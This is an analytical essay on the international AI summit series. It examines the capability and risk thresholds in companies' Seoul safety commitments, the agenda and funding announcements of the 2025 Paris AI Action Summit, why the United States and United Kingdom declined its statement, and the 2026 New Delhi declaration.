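The weakest figure in the example is the estimate that the model adds 5 in 100,000. If the experts could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure lies between 0.5 and 50 in 100,000. A filter that removes 90% of the risk would leave between 0.05 and 5 in 100,000. A threshold of this kind can't settle the decision, because the remaining risk could be anywhere from a twentieth of the limit to five times the limit.

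Errors of that size are quite plausible. Koessler and colleagues explain that there are few past incidents to learn from and that rare catastrophes are hard to estimate in any field. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might want to carry out an attack and how capable they are.

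The Seoul text lets companies base thresholds on estimates of risk, a model's capabilities or other factors. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. In the version of its policy that METR examined, Anthropic set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. OpenAI had a similar threshold for biological and chemical threats, which compares the help a novice gets from the model with the help available from 2021 tools, so the baseline stays fixed.

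Companies can test for abilities like these by asking the model questions written by biologists, or by comparing how well people do a task with and without its help. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to apply stricter safeguards it described in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such rules "if-then commitments".

However, a capability is only a stand-in for risk. The same model is more dangerous in a world with many capable terrorists than in one with few. Koessler and colleagues noted that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster, not how likely this was, which could make a threshold needlessly strict. They recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. Ziosi and colleagues added that this approach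 works poorly for some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, because tests of a model's performance don't reveal them. These are largely the harms that critics of the Bletchley Park summit thought it had neglected.

Capabilities have also turned out to be harder to measure than companies hoped. The Seoul text includes the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its thresholds had been far more ambiguous than it anticipated. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. The *International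 AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models had crossed a threshold.

### Companies that set their own limits

The main objection to the Seoul commitments is that each company writes its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether it has reached a threshold. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company can use the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the answer it wants, and they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits. Anthropic's experience supports the objection. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, one reason the company gave for rewriting its policy in February 2026 was that it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

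In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not keep risk acceptable. It argued that stopping alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". If even the first company to publish this kind of policy can't keep its strictest promise alone, other companies are unlikely to do better without a rule that binds them all.

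Defenders of the commitments reply that outsiders can check a public limit. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that the pledges would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. He was right about changes to the limits. Within three weeks, Williams and Freund, who work at the same centre, set out which of Anthropic's promises had weakened and which had not. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, the latest numbered 3.4, and anyone can compare them. The Seoul deadline gave other companies a reason to publish documents that outsiders could check in the same way.

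It is much harder to check whether a limit is strict enough, or whether a company has kept to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, but inexperience explains only part of the low scores, since a company that matched the highest-scoring framework on each criterion would score 54%.

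When Computer Weekly asked in May 2024 whether voluntary promises were enough, Britain's science and technology ministry answered that the agreements "speak for themselves". Legislators elsewhere have since gone further. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk based on what their models can do. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework with thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that a company there faces a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because the company still writes the thresholds itself, it can choose vague ones, which are harder to violate.

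## Widening the agenda: the Paris AI Action Summit of 2025

The companies' safety frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. By then the hosts had made safety part of one of the summit's five tracks. France, with India as co-chair, turned a meeting about the most capable models into a general conference on AI, with a week of public events around it and a large investment drive.

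### Five tracks instead of one subject

French President Emmanuel Macron decided to host a summit soon after Bletchley Park. In March 2024 he put Anne Bouverot in charge, according to the French United Nations association (AFNU, 2025). Bouverot is an engineer and company director who had co-chaired France's national commission on AI. *Anne Bouverot, President Macron’s Special Envoy for AI, calls for action* (Haddad, 2024) reports that by July she was calling the event the AI Action Summit and asking for more than "commitments". Working groups for the summit's five tracks began meeting that summer. The new agenda therefore took shape well before Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025.

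| Track | Envoy | Subject | Place in the final statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Martin Tisné | Shared data, open models and tools | A new platform and incubator |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Jobs, training, and talks between employers and workers | A planned network of observatories |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Wider use of AI, copyright, languages and the media | A priority on innovation and market concentration |
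| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Safety, security and disinformation | Three sentences on trust and safety |
| Global governance | Henri Verdier | Who makes the rules and how they fit together | Support for a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel |

More than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and NGOs took part in the five groups, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. India had members in all of them and co-chaired the one on governance.

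Bouverot explained the change of name in a podcast interview quoted in *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025). Safety, she said, "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and holds people back. After two summits, she also wanted to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet". On 5 February she told French MPs that the organisers wanted to make AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry and education. She also named a clear economic aim, which was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025).

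The governance track had another reason to involve more countries. By the organisers' count, only seven countries, including France, took part in all the main international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none.

Macron was blunt about the summit's economic aim, telling investors on the first evening that they had to "choose Europe and France for AI" and that this was exactly what the summit was about (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). France had a model developer to promote, Mistral AI, and Neuillé recalls that French negotiators had tried to loosen the EU's AI Act partly for the company's benefit. Britain had also used its summit to court investors, but had kept investors off the agenda.

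### What public-interest AI means

Velasco and colleagues define public-interest AI as systems whose primary goal is to serve "the collective well-being and long-term interests of society". The summit's organisers wanted it to address three problems. The gap was widening between people who control AI and people who only use it. A few private companies were making most of the progress, which left many governments with no leverage over an important technology. Researchers were also missing chances to solve problems such as cancer because data was scarce and projects were scattered.

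Tisné, who also ran a philanthropic fund called the AI Collaborative, thought the bottleneck was data, not computing power (Kahn, 2025, *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*). Any number of people can use a dataset at once, but a company that pays to build one can often recover the cost only by keeping competitors out. Data in a language with few paying customers may never repay its cost. Governments hold much of the missing data, and Tisné wanted them to share it in a way that protects privacy.

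Suppose researchers want to train a model to spot a rare cancer. Each hospital has a few hundred scans, too few to train on, and none can post its patients' records online. A public-interest fund could pay to put the scans into one format, remove the names and run a secure system through which approved researchers use them. Tisné also favoured small models built for a single task like this one, since they need less energy and developers can check them for bias more easily.

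The definition's weak point is that it depends on purpose, which outsiders can't observe, and almost any company can describe its product as good for society. The organisers' other criteria, such as open access and independence from large suppliers, are easier to check. But they can conflict with each other, because a dataset open to everyone is also open to the biggest companies, which have the most computing power to exploit it.

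### Where safety went

Poupard, a former head of France's cybersecurity agency, ran the trust track with more than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies. The organisers promised work on cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use and the manipulation of information. They also planned to "take stock" of the companies' voluntary commitments. On 11 February, 250 to 300 AI developers and security specialists were due to spend half a day practising responses to cyber crises involving AI systems. The press kit's account of the track does not mention loss of control, which had been half of the British agenda.

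On 3 February, a week before the summit, France added to the network of testing bodies by announcing INESIA, its equivalent of an AI safety institute.

The first full International AI Safety Report came out five days before that, and the organisers assigned it to the trust track. The law firm Akin's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* describes the track's aim as building trust on "an objective scientific consensus on safety and security issues". But the organisers seem to have thought that work on this consensus was already under way. In the AI Action Summit press kit, they credited Bletchley Park with starting it and said "the time has come" for technical solutions and common standards. Researchers held their own conference on 6 and 7 February, before the leaders arrived.

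In their joint statement, governments did not mention the report but reaffirmed their support for a UN scientific panel that did not exist yet and would cover some of the same ground. This was a poor reception for the report, though it did not require anyone at the summit to reject a finding.

### The money: pledges, targets and public funds

The sums announced in Paris ranged from $400 million to €200 billion, and they are not comparable.

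| Announcement | Amount | Who was to pay | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI, initial funding | $400 million | French government, foundations and companies | Pledged at launch |
| Current AI, five-year goal | $2.5 billion | Donors still to be found | Target |
| AI investment in France | €109 billion | Companies, investment funds and the United Arab Emirates | Pledges, some made earlier |
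| InvestAI, the EU's plan | €200 billion | About €50 billion public, the rest private | Target |
| Coalition for Sustainable AI | None announced | n/a | n/a |

Current AI, the foundation that came out of the public-interest track, makes grants for datasets, open-source tools and audits of AI systems. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists seven core partners: the French government, the AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce, and the Ford, MacArthur and McGovern foundations. It does not break down the $400 million, so the public share is unknown. Eight other governments (Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland) promised support, but the announcement gives no amounts. Google's money is useful, but it is awkward for one of the largest AI companies to be a core partner in a body meant to make the industry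 less concentrated.

The MacArthur Foundation says the partners "aim" to raise $2.5 billion over five years, more than six times what they had. At the hearing on 5 February, the committee's chair described a foundation endowed with €2.5 billion, which got the currency wrong and implied that the money had already been raised.

**The €109 billion for France** was, in Macron's words, private investment, foreign and French. The largest pledges listed by Stargardter, a Reuters journalist, were up to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm. These two make up 64% of the total if it counts the Emirati pledge at its maximum. The Emirati figure is an estimate of what a data centre campus of up to one gigawatt would cost, and the French presidency put it at €30 billion to €50 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The presidency also named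 the Emirates themselves as the investor, so the investment was "private" mainly in the sense that French taxpayers would not pay for it. Even that became less clear in May, when France's national investment bank joined the venture to build a campus, according to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025).

Other items were old or tentative. Amazon had pledged its €1.2 billion the previous May, as part of a plan that runs to 2031. The computing company Fluidstack had signed a memorandum of understanding for a supercomputer with a first phase worth €10 billion. Macron said that the summit "confirmed" these investments, which is accurate for the older ones, but headlines that called the whole €109 billion new money were wrong. He also compared the total with recent American announcements, presumably Stargate, a private plan for $500 billion over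 four years. The two amounts are about the same per head of population, but the French pledges, unlike Stargate, had no common deadline.

**The EU's €200 billion** is the least firm figure. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched an initiative to "mobilise" that amount. In EU usage, this means attracting other investors' money by having the public budget bear some of the risk. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, later told MPs that €50 billion would be public, including €20 billion for very large computing centres called gigafactories (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025). The remaining €150 billion matches what a group of more than 60 European companies planned to invest over five years.

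Some of the public money was not new either. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) says the Commission's first contribution would come from existing programmes, such as the research fund Horizon Europe. The Commission planned four gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced chips.

**The Coalition for Sustainable AI** had no money to distribute. France set it up with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology. According to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), it began with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies. Ten governments, including Britain's, and five international organisations supported it. Nvidia, IBM and Mistral AI joined, but the list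 of founders does not include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, which run or rent many of the largest data centres. Members promised dialogue and joint projects. More than 30 public and private partners had also drawn up a plan for common standards on measuring AI's environmental impact. The plan may prove more useful than those promises, because nobody can hold companies to an energy target without an agreed way to measure energy use.

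There was some tension between this coalition and the investment drive. The organisers warned that AI's energy needs would be ten times higher in 2026 than in 2023 and called the trend "untenable". Macron, meanwhile, used the slogan "plug, baby, plug" to invite companies to build more data centres. He argued that French electricity is plentiful and mostly nuclear. France exported a net 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, and a one-gigawatt campus running at full power all year would use 8.76, about a tenth of that. The exported electricity could therefore supply several such campuses, but neighbouring countries would lose low-carbon electricity they now import and might burn more gas to replace it.

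### Reading the Paris statement

The statement's six priorities are wider access to AI; AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; sustainability; and better coordination of international governance. Safety appears only in the second priority, as one of seven adjectives. A note in Digital Watch's version limits the whole statement to civilian uses.

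Governments went further on open models in Paris than at Bletchley Park, where participants had not agreed about them. They backed solutions "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks", though the final condition allows any state to restrict such models at home.

The governments discuss risk only in the fifth of six paragraphs. They commend the two earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see, and to continue work on transparency. They do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, or use the term "frontier AI". They also do not ask whether companies had published the frameworks due that week.

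Most of the declaration's verbs describe what governments have already done or what they recognise. They "have launched" a public-interest platform, "have discussed" energy, and "recognize the need" to learn more about AI and jobs. One product with a set date was an observatory on energy and AI, which the International Energy Agency was to open on 10 April, according to Climate Action. Chappaz told MPs that the declaration aimed to control the use of algorithms in sensitive fields, but it contains no such provision. The governments say they look forward to several AI events, in Kigali and elsewhere, but do not mention another summit in their own series.

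The governance track's main result was a map of who governs what in AI, but governments cut it from the final text. A group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations had worked towards the map for seven months. The group's two chairs, Singh and Verdier, described the work in their own names in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

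Climate Action counted 63 endorsers, including 61 countries, while the official list from the Prime Minister of Canada has 60. Early counts were provisional, as the French presidency told Reuters that more countries might sign in the hours after the event.

The number of signatories had doubled since Bletchley Park, but six of the original 28 countries are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The last two openly declined to endorse the statement.

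### What the wider agenda gained and lost

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and several safety researchers agreed. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, was surprised by how few policymakers in Paris seemed to grasp how soon powerful systems could arrive. Amodei had an interest in making this criticism, since Anthropic already had a safety framework and would lose less than most competitors from closer scrutiny. But the complaint doesn't depend on his motives, because this was the only international forum for the most capable models, while copyright, jobs and energy all had others.

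Velasco and colleagues had foreseen this problem, warning before the summit that a wider scope could shift attention from the few developers of advanced AI to a much larger group of technology companies, and draw the summits into older disputes such as the regulation of social media. Neuillé also feared that France would dilute the progress of the earlier summits.

Defenders of the wider agenda began with the countries that build no frontier models. These countries have few developers to regulate, so their leaders have little reason to attend a summit focused on developers. Chappaz told MPs that France had invited countries from around the world because AI must also benefit those without AI companies. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned the summit about a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", according to the United Nations. eTrade for all, a digital trade partnership led by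 the UN's trade and development body, judged the summit a success that brought "much-needed clarity" to the debate. Even Velasco and colleagues conceded that a summit devoted only to safety could seem too negative.

The list of endorsers gives the defenders some support, since seven African countries endorsed the Paris statement, compared with three at Bletchley Park. However, France also invited far more governments, so it is impossible to tell how many came because of the agenda. The statement was also easy to endorse because it required so little of governments.

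The defenders' argument also explains the five tracks better than it explains the thin paragraph on risk. Nine months earlier in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, had endorsed a text that covered innovation and inclusion and also named specific severe risks. A host who wants to cover all of these could follow Velasco and colleagues' proposal for two tracks, one on advanced AI for the countries and companies that build it, and another on public benefits for a much wider group.

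## Agreeing a text: why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign in Paris

On 11 February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement, although it demanded so little that France could reasonably expect almost everyone to endorse it. Neither government named a sentence it could not accept, so working out why they declined means comparing the text with what officials said and when they said it.

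### From the leaked draft to the refusals

In the week before the summit, *Leaked*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reproduced a complete draft dated 30 January. The final statement is almost identical. France filled in the number of participating countries and tidied some punctuation and abbreviations, but the priorities and the paragraph on safety stayed the same. A late cut to the passage on mapping AI governance, made after the EU had voted, only restored the wording of 30 January. That cut is the only visible change from the final days that could have been a concession to Washington or London.

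The article also said an American signature was doubtful because the draft focused on "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability". Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told the site that the draft offered nothing but platitudes and that signing something like it would not be in the new American administration's interests. If the United States declined, he added, Britain "should strongly consider also declining to sign".

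By Monday 10 February the American objections were public. Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, told Politico that Britain "was in negotiations" and called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, had stayed at home, citing domestic priorities. International Intrigue's *Paris AI Summit hangs in the balance* repeated conference gossip that he wanted to avoid a quarrel between Washington and Paris.

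Vice President JD Vance spoke on Tuesday morning. Just before 2 p.m., LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) reported that Downing Street would not comment on "live" discussions. Three hours later, LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reported Britain's official explanation. According to the Law Gazette, the United States declined to explain its decision not to sign.

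### The American refusal and Vance's speech

Without an official explanation, the best evidence on the American decision is press reporting and Vance's speech, which suggest somewhat different objections. According to CSIS's summary of the reports, American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. A *Times* article reposted by Storyfa adds that they had pushed France to remove language such as "international frameworks". PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025) reports that a source close to the organisers told Reuters the organisers had expected the refusal.

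Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four aims: keeping American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and ensuring that workers benefit from it. On workers, Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* reports his argument that AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings".

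Vance argued that AI advances when innovators take risks, so strict rules could kill the industry before it has shown what it can do. He also said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", the companies already in the lead, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The usual reasoning is that a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over many customers, while a start-up can't. Vance made this complaint about the EU's data protection law, which he said made selling in Europe so complicated that small firms gave up. He objected to another EU law, the Digital Services Act, because he believed it pushed American companies into censorship by making them police "so-called misinformation".

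Vance was open to some international rules. He asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it, and offered to work with other countries on those terms. The American position later hardened, at least in public. In New Delhi a year later, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams.

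Vance also warned that buying cheap technology from authoritarian suppliers "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW. CSIS interpreted his remarks on such regimes as hinting at China, which endorsed the statement that the United States refused to sign.

Vance's speech was mainly directed at European law, and most of it does not work as an argument against the Paris statement. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a sympathetic commentary from an American think tank, also reads the speech as a rejection of European-style regulation. The statement created no rules and barely mentioned safety, and one of its priorities, "avoiding market concentration", is close to Vance's own complaint about incumbents. CSIS even thought that the administration agreed with Macron's shift from risks to opportunity and investment. Macron used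 his closing address to call for less red tape, though he insisted that some regulation was needed for people to trust AI.

Vance's speech does bear on two parts of the statement. The administration regarded the policing of misinformation as censorship, so it would have had trouble with the promise on "information integrity". The signatories also wanted AI to take account of international frameworks. They did not say which ones, but they had just listed the EU's work among the initiatives they acknowledged. An American lawyer could have read this as a polite endorsement of the laws Vance was attacking.

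### Britain's official reasons

According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Patrick Vallance, a minister, repeated this wording on 26 February when a peer asked whether the government would suggest amendments (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Another minister used it in a letter of 24 July (Twycross, 2025).

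The text supports both complaints. On governance, the endorsers acknowledged nine sets of existing initiatives, including the UN's and the G20's, and promised "to align on-going governance efforts", but they did not say what each body should do.

Britain complained about the statement's treatment of national security. It could hardly have expected a passage on military systems, because the statement covered only civil uses of AI. But terrorists' misuse of commercial AI also threatens national security. Governments had addressed that threat at both earlier summits, but they did not in Paris.

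Other British accounts suggest that Britain wanted something removed from the text. Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, said on the day that there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025). A government source told Reuters that the declaration contained specific language Britain had been unable to amend. Someone close to the government called the wording "too restrictive", according to a *Financial Times* report reposted in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. The complaints that the text was too vague and too restrictive could be consistent if they concerned different sentences. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

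Parliament did not learn much more. In the House of Lords on 29 April, Susan Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked which words the government had wanted to remove. Vallance offered to write to her with the "precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025).

### Whether Britain followed Washington

Many observers suspected that Britain refused because the United States did. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, gave strategic alignment with Washington as one of two apparent motives in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*. The timing is compatible with this, since Britain was still negotiating on the Monday, after the American objections had become public, and refused the next day. Bradley's advice shows that people familiar with British AI policy had thought of following the Americans before the summit opened, but he no longer worked for the government and there is no evidence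 that ministers listened to him.

Downing Street denied any link, and on 12 February the minister Alex Norris said that Britain was not simply following the United States, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025). The prime minister's spokesperson had told journalists on Tuesday 11 February that they "were not aware of the US reasons or position", which is hard to believe because newspapers had already reported the objections and Kyle had said that Britain "absolutely" engaged with the United States. The spokesperson may have meant only that Washington had given no formal explanation.

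The agreements Britain did join in Paris are better evidence of independence. In a written answer of 7 March, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Clark listed agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's impact on the workforce. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition names Britain, but not the United States, as a supporter of the Coalition for Sustainable AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, along with German, Italian and South Korean bodies, also co-signed *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), an analysis of cyber risks by the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI.

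Britain clearly did not share the reported American dislike of the word "sustainable". Its support for the cybersecurity paper also fits its complaint that the main statement had too little on security. But a government that wanted to avoid embarrassing Washington could have done the same, since its name would attract far less notice on a technical paper than on the leaders' declaration.

Britain probably declined to sign both because it had a real complaint about the text and because the American refusal made that complaint much easier to act on. Had the United States signed, Britain would have split from it as well as from Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and the host, France. The two countries have made the same choice about endorsing the leaders' text at all four summits, although close allies would often agree anyway. The most useful evidence would be a dated list of Britain's proposed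 amendments. If it showed that British officials had asked for stronger language on security in January, before the American objections surfaced, the official account would be much more convincing.

### The passages in dispute

| Passage or omission | Likely objector | Objection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inclusive", "diversity" and "sustainable", including in the title | United States | Social and environmental aims that the administration opposed | Press reports, no official confirmation |
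| AI that takes account of "international frameworks" | United States | Could lend support to foreign rules for American companies | Reported request to remove it; the reason is inferred |
| Support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel | United States | Too much multilateralism | General objection reported; the passage is inferred |
| Work on risks to "information integrity" | United States | Could justify what Vance called censorship | Inferred from the speech |
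| A promise to "align" governance efforts | United Kingdom | Does not say which body does what | Official reason; the passage is inferred |
| No mention of weapons or cyberattacks | United Kingdom | Ducks the hard questions on national security | Official reason; the omission is inferred |
| Unidentified wording | United Kingdom | "Too restrictive" | One anonymous source |

### Weaker texts and missing signatures

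The United States, where most frontier developers are based, and the United Kingdom, which started the summit series, did not sign France's text even though it was weak. Drafters often weaken a text to gain signatures, which helps when governments are afraid of obligations. But the reported American objections were mostly to vocabulary, and Britain's official complaint was that the text was already too weak.

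Satisfying both countries would have been hard. France might have won over the Americans by dropping "inclusive", "sustainable" and the references to the UN, but that would have made the text less appealing to developing countries without addressing Britain's objections. A paragraph on biological weapons and cyberattacks might have been enough for Britain. China and India had accepted similar language at Bletchley Park, so adding it would not necessarily have lost many signatures. France itself may have been the obstacle, since Bouverot had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer.

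France also had little time to negotiate with the Trump administration, which took office 17 days before the EU's governments approved the text. After that, a large change might have required the EU to approve the text again. A host should therefore ask the governments least likely to sign which passages they want deleted before it sends the EU a final version.

A government with limited doubts can endorse a declaration and record a reservation instead of refusing. According to the Council of the European Union, Italy voted for the EU's endorsement but stated that it would decide later whether to join the public-interest platform, because it had too few details. A host can offer every delegation this option. It can also keep the joint declaration short and neutral and put specific promises into separate agreements. This arrangement let Britain join several projects in Paris without endorsing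 the main text. But it leaves even less in the declaration, and vagueness can also draw objections. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it was so vague.

If a host still has to choose between a detailed text and a wider set of signatories, the choice should depend on what the text is for. A declaration meant to show that the major powers share a concern loses most of its value if one of them does not sign, so it makes sense to give up detail to keep them. A plan for testing models or setting risk thresholds needs governments that will do the work. Ten such governments, if they include the countries where the developers are, are worth more than sixty that endorse the plan and do nothing.

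## Getting all the main powers to sign: the New Delhi summit of 2026

India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and sought a wider set of signatories. The United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and all 27 members of the EU endorsed its declaration, which no earlier host had managed. India settled a short text before the leaders arrived and left out almost every phrase that had caused disagreement in Paris. It put more specific plans into separate, optional documents.

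### What India wanted

Earlier hosts had paid more attention to the companies and countries that build AI models, while India was more interested in how everyone else could use them, for example in farming, health care and schools. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, argues that developing countries can learn from one another about using AI because their problems are alike. An AI tool that helps overstretched clinics in one country may well help those in others.

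The organisers gave the summit one "mantra", impact, and three "sutras", or themes, called People, Planet and Progress. Seven "chakras", or working groups, prepared the results. The groups covered skills and jobs, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, resilience and energy efficiency, science, wider access to resources such as chips and data, and AI for economic growth and social good.

India also wanted to speak for developing countries and offer a "third way" between the large AI powers. In NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute said that no country rejected the idea of a two-way race between America and China more confidently. But on 20 February, during the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains for chips and minerals. The Asia Group's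 *The Big Picture* (2026) interprets this as hedging, because India has separate mineral agreements with Argentina, Chile and Zambia.

### A summit and a trade fair at one venue

About 150 people attended the Bletchley Park summit. Estimates for New Delhi range from 300,000 (Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale*, 2026) to 600,000 (Singh and colleagues). Twenty-two heads of state or government came, along with more than 300 exhibitors. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's technology ministry, said the government had opened up the event so that more people could hear leading thinkers. The Brookings commentators, who took part, called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

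The crowds and the leaders' security interfered with each other. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, reported long queues, road closures that jammed traffic across the city, and delegates who could not get to their own panels. On 19 February the organisers restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security reasons, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke to a hall that was more than half empty. The organisers also expelled a university from the exhibition for passing off a Chinese robot dog as an Indian invention. Future hosts could avoid much of the congestion by holding the public exhibition and the leaders' meeting on different days.

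The event was a success as a trade fair. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and other advanced technology within two years (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) puts the total at more than $250 billion for infrastructure plus $20 billion for advanced technology.

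The two largest pledges do not fit the minister's timetable. Reliance Industries promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Group promised $100 billion by 2035. If both companies spend at an even rate, they will invest roughly $50 billion in the first two years, a quarter of what Vaishnaw expected from all investors. Some of the other announcements repeated earlier ones, as had happened in Paris. The Asia Group notes that Microsoft's $50 billion, which is for developing countries in general, was an existing commitment, and that Google was restating its plan for a $15 billion AI hub in the city of Visakhapatnam. In one of the new deals, a group led by the investment firm Blackstone put $600 million into Neysa, an Indian company that rents out computing power for AI.

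Much of this money is for data centres, and India's capacity is forecast to grow from 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 by 2030. Singh and colleagues point out that most Indian data centres are in cities that are already very short of water, and that developers can build one without a full environmental impact assessment. At the same summit, India signed voluntary principles in favour of energy-efficient AI.

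### Reading the New Delhi Declaration

In the preamble, governments agree that the benefits of AI should be shared by all humanity. They promise to work towards a "shared understanding" of how AI could serve people, "while respecting national sovereignty". A short passage on each of the seven working groups follows. Most open with a general remark about why the subject matters and end by acknowledging what the group produced.

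| Subject | What the group produced | Governments' verb |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for sharing basic resources and supporting local innovation | "take note of" |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses for others to copy | "take note of" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools, tests and good practice, with a guidance note | "recognize" |
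| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions, which links research bodies | "take note of" |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging lessons on the use of AI | "take note of" |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development | "take note of" |
| Resilience and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI | "recognize" |
| Resilience and efficiency | A playbook on infrastructure | "take note of" |

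As in Seoul, noting a document does not mean approving it. "Recognize" expresses slightly more support, and the strongest wording is for the principles for efficient AI, which governments accept "would guide us". Governments do not promise to carry out any of these plans. They also set no deadlines, offer no money and do not mention the next summit.

The terms "safety", "risk", "frontier", "governance" and "human rights" do not appear in the declaration. Governments say they want AI that is "secure, trustworthy and robust" and consider it important to understand "potential security aspects" better, but they do not name any danger. Nolan lists ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions, but neither term is in the text.

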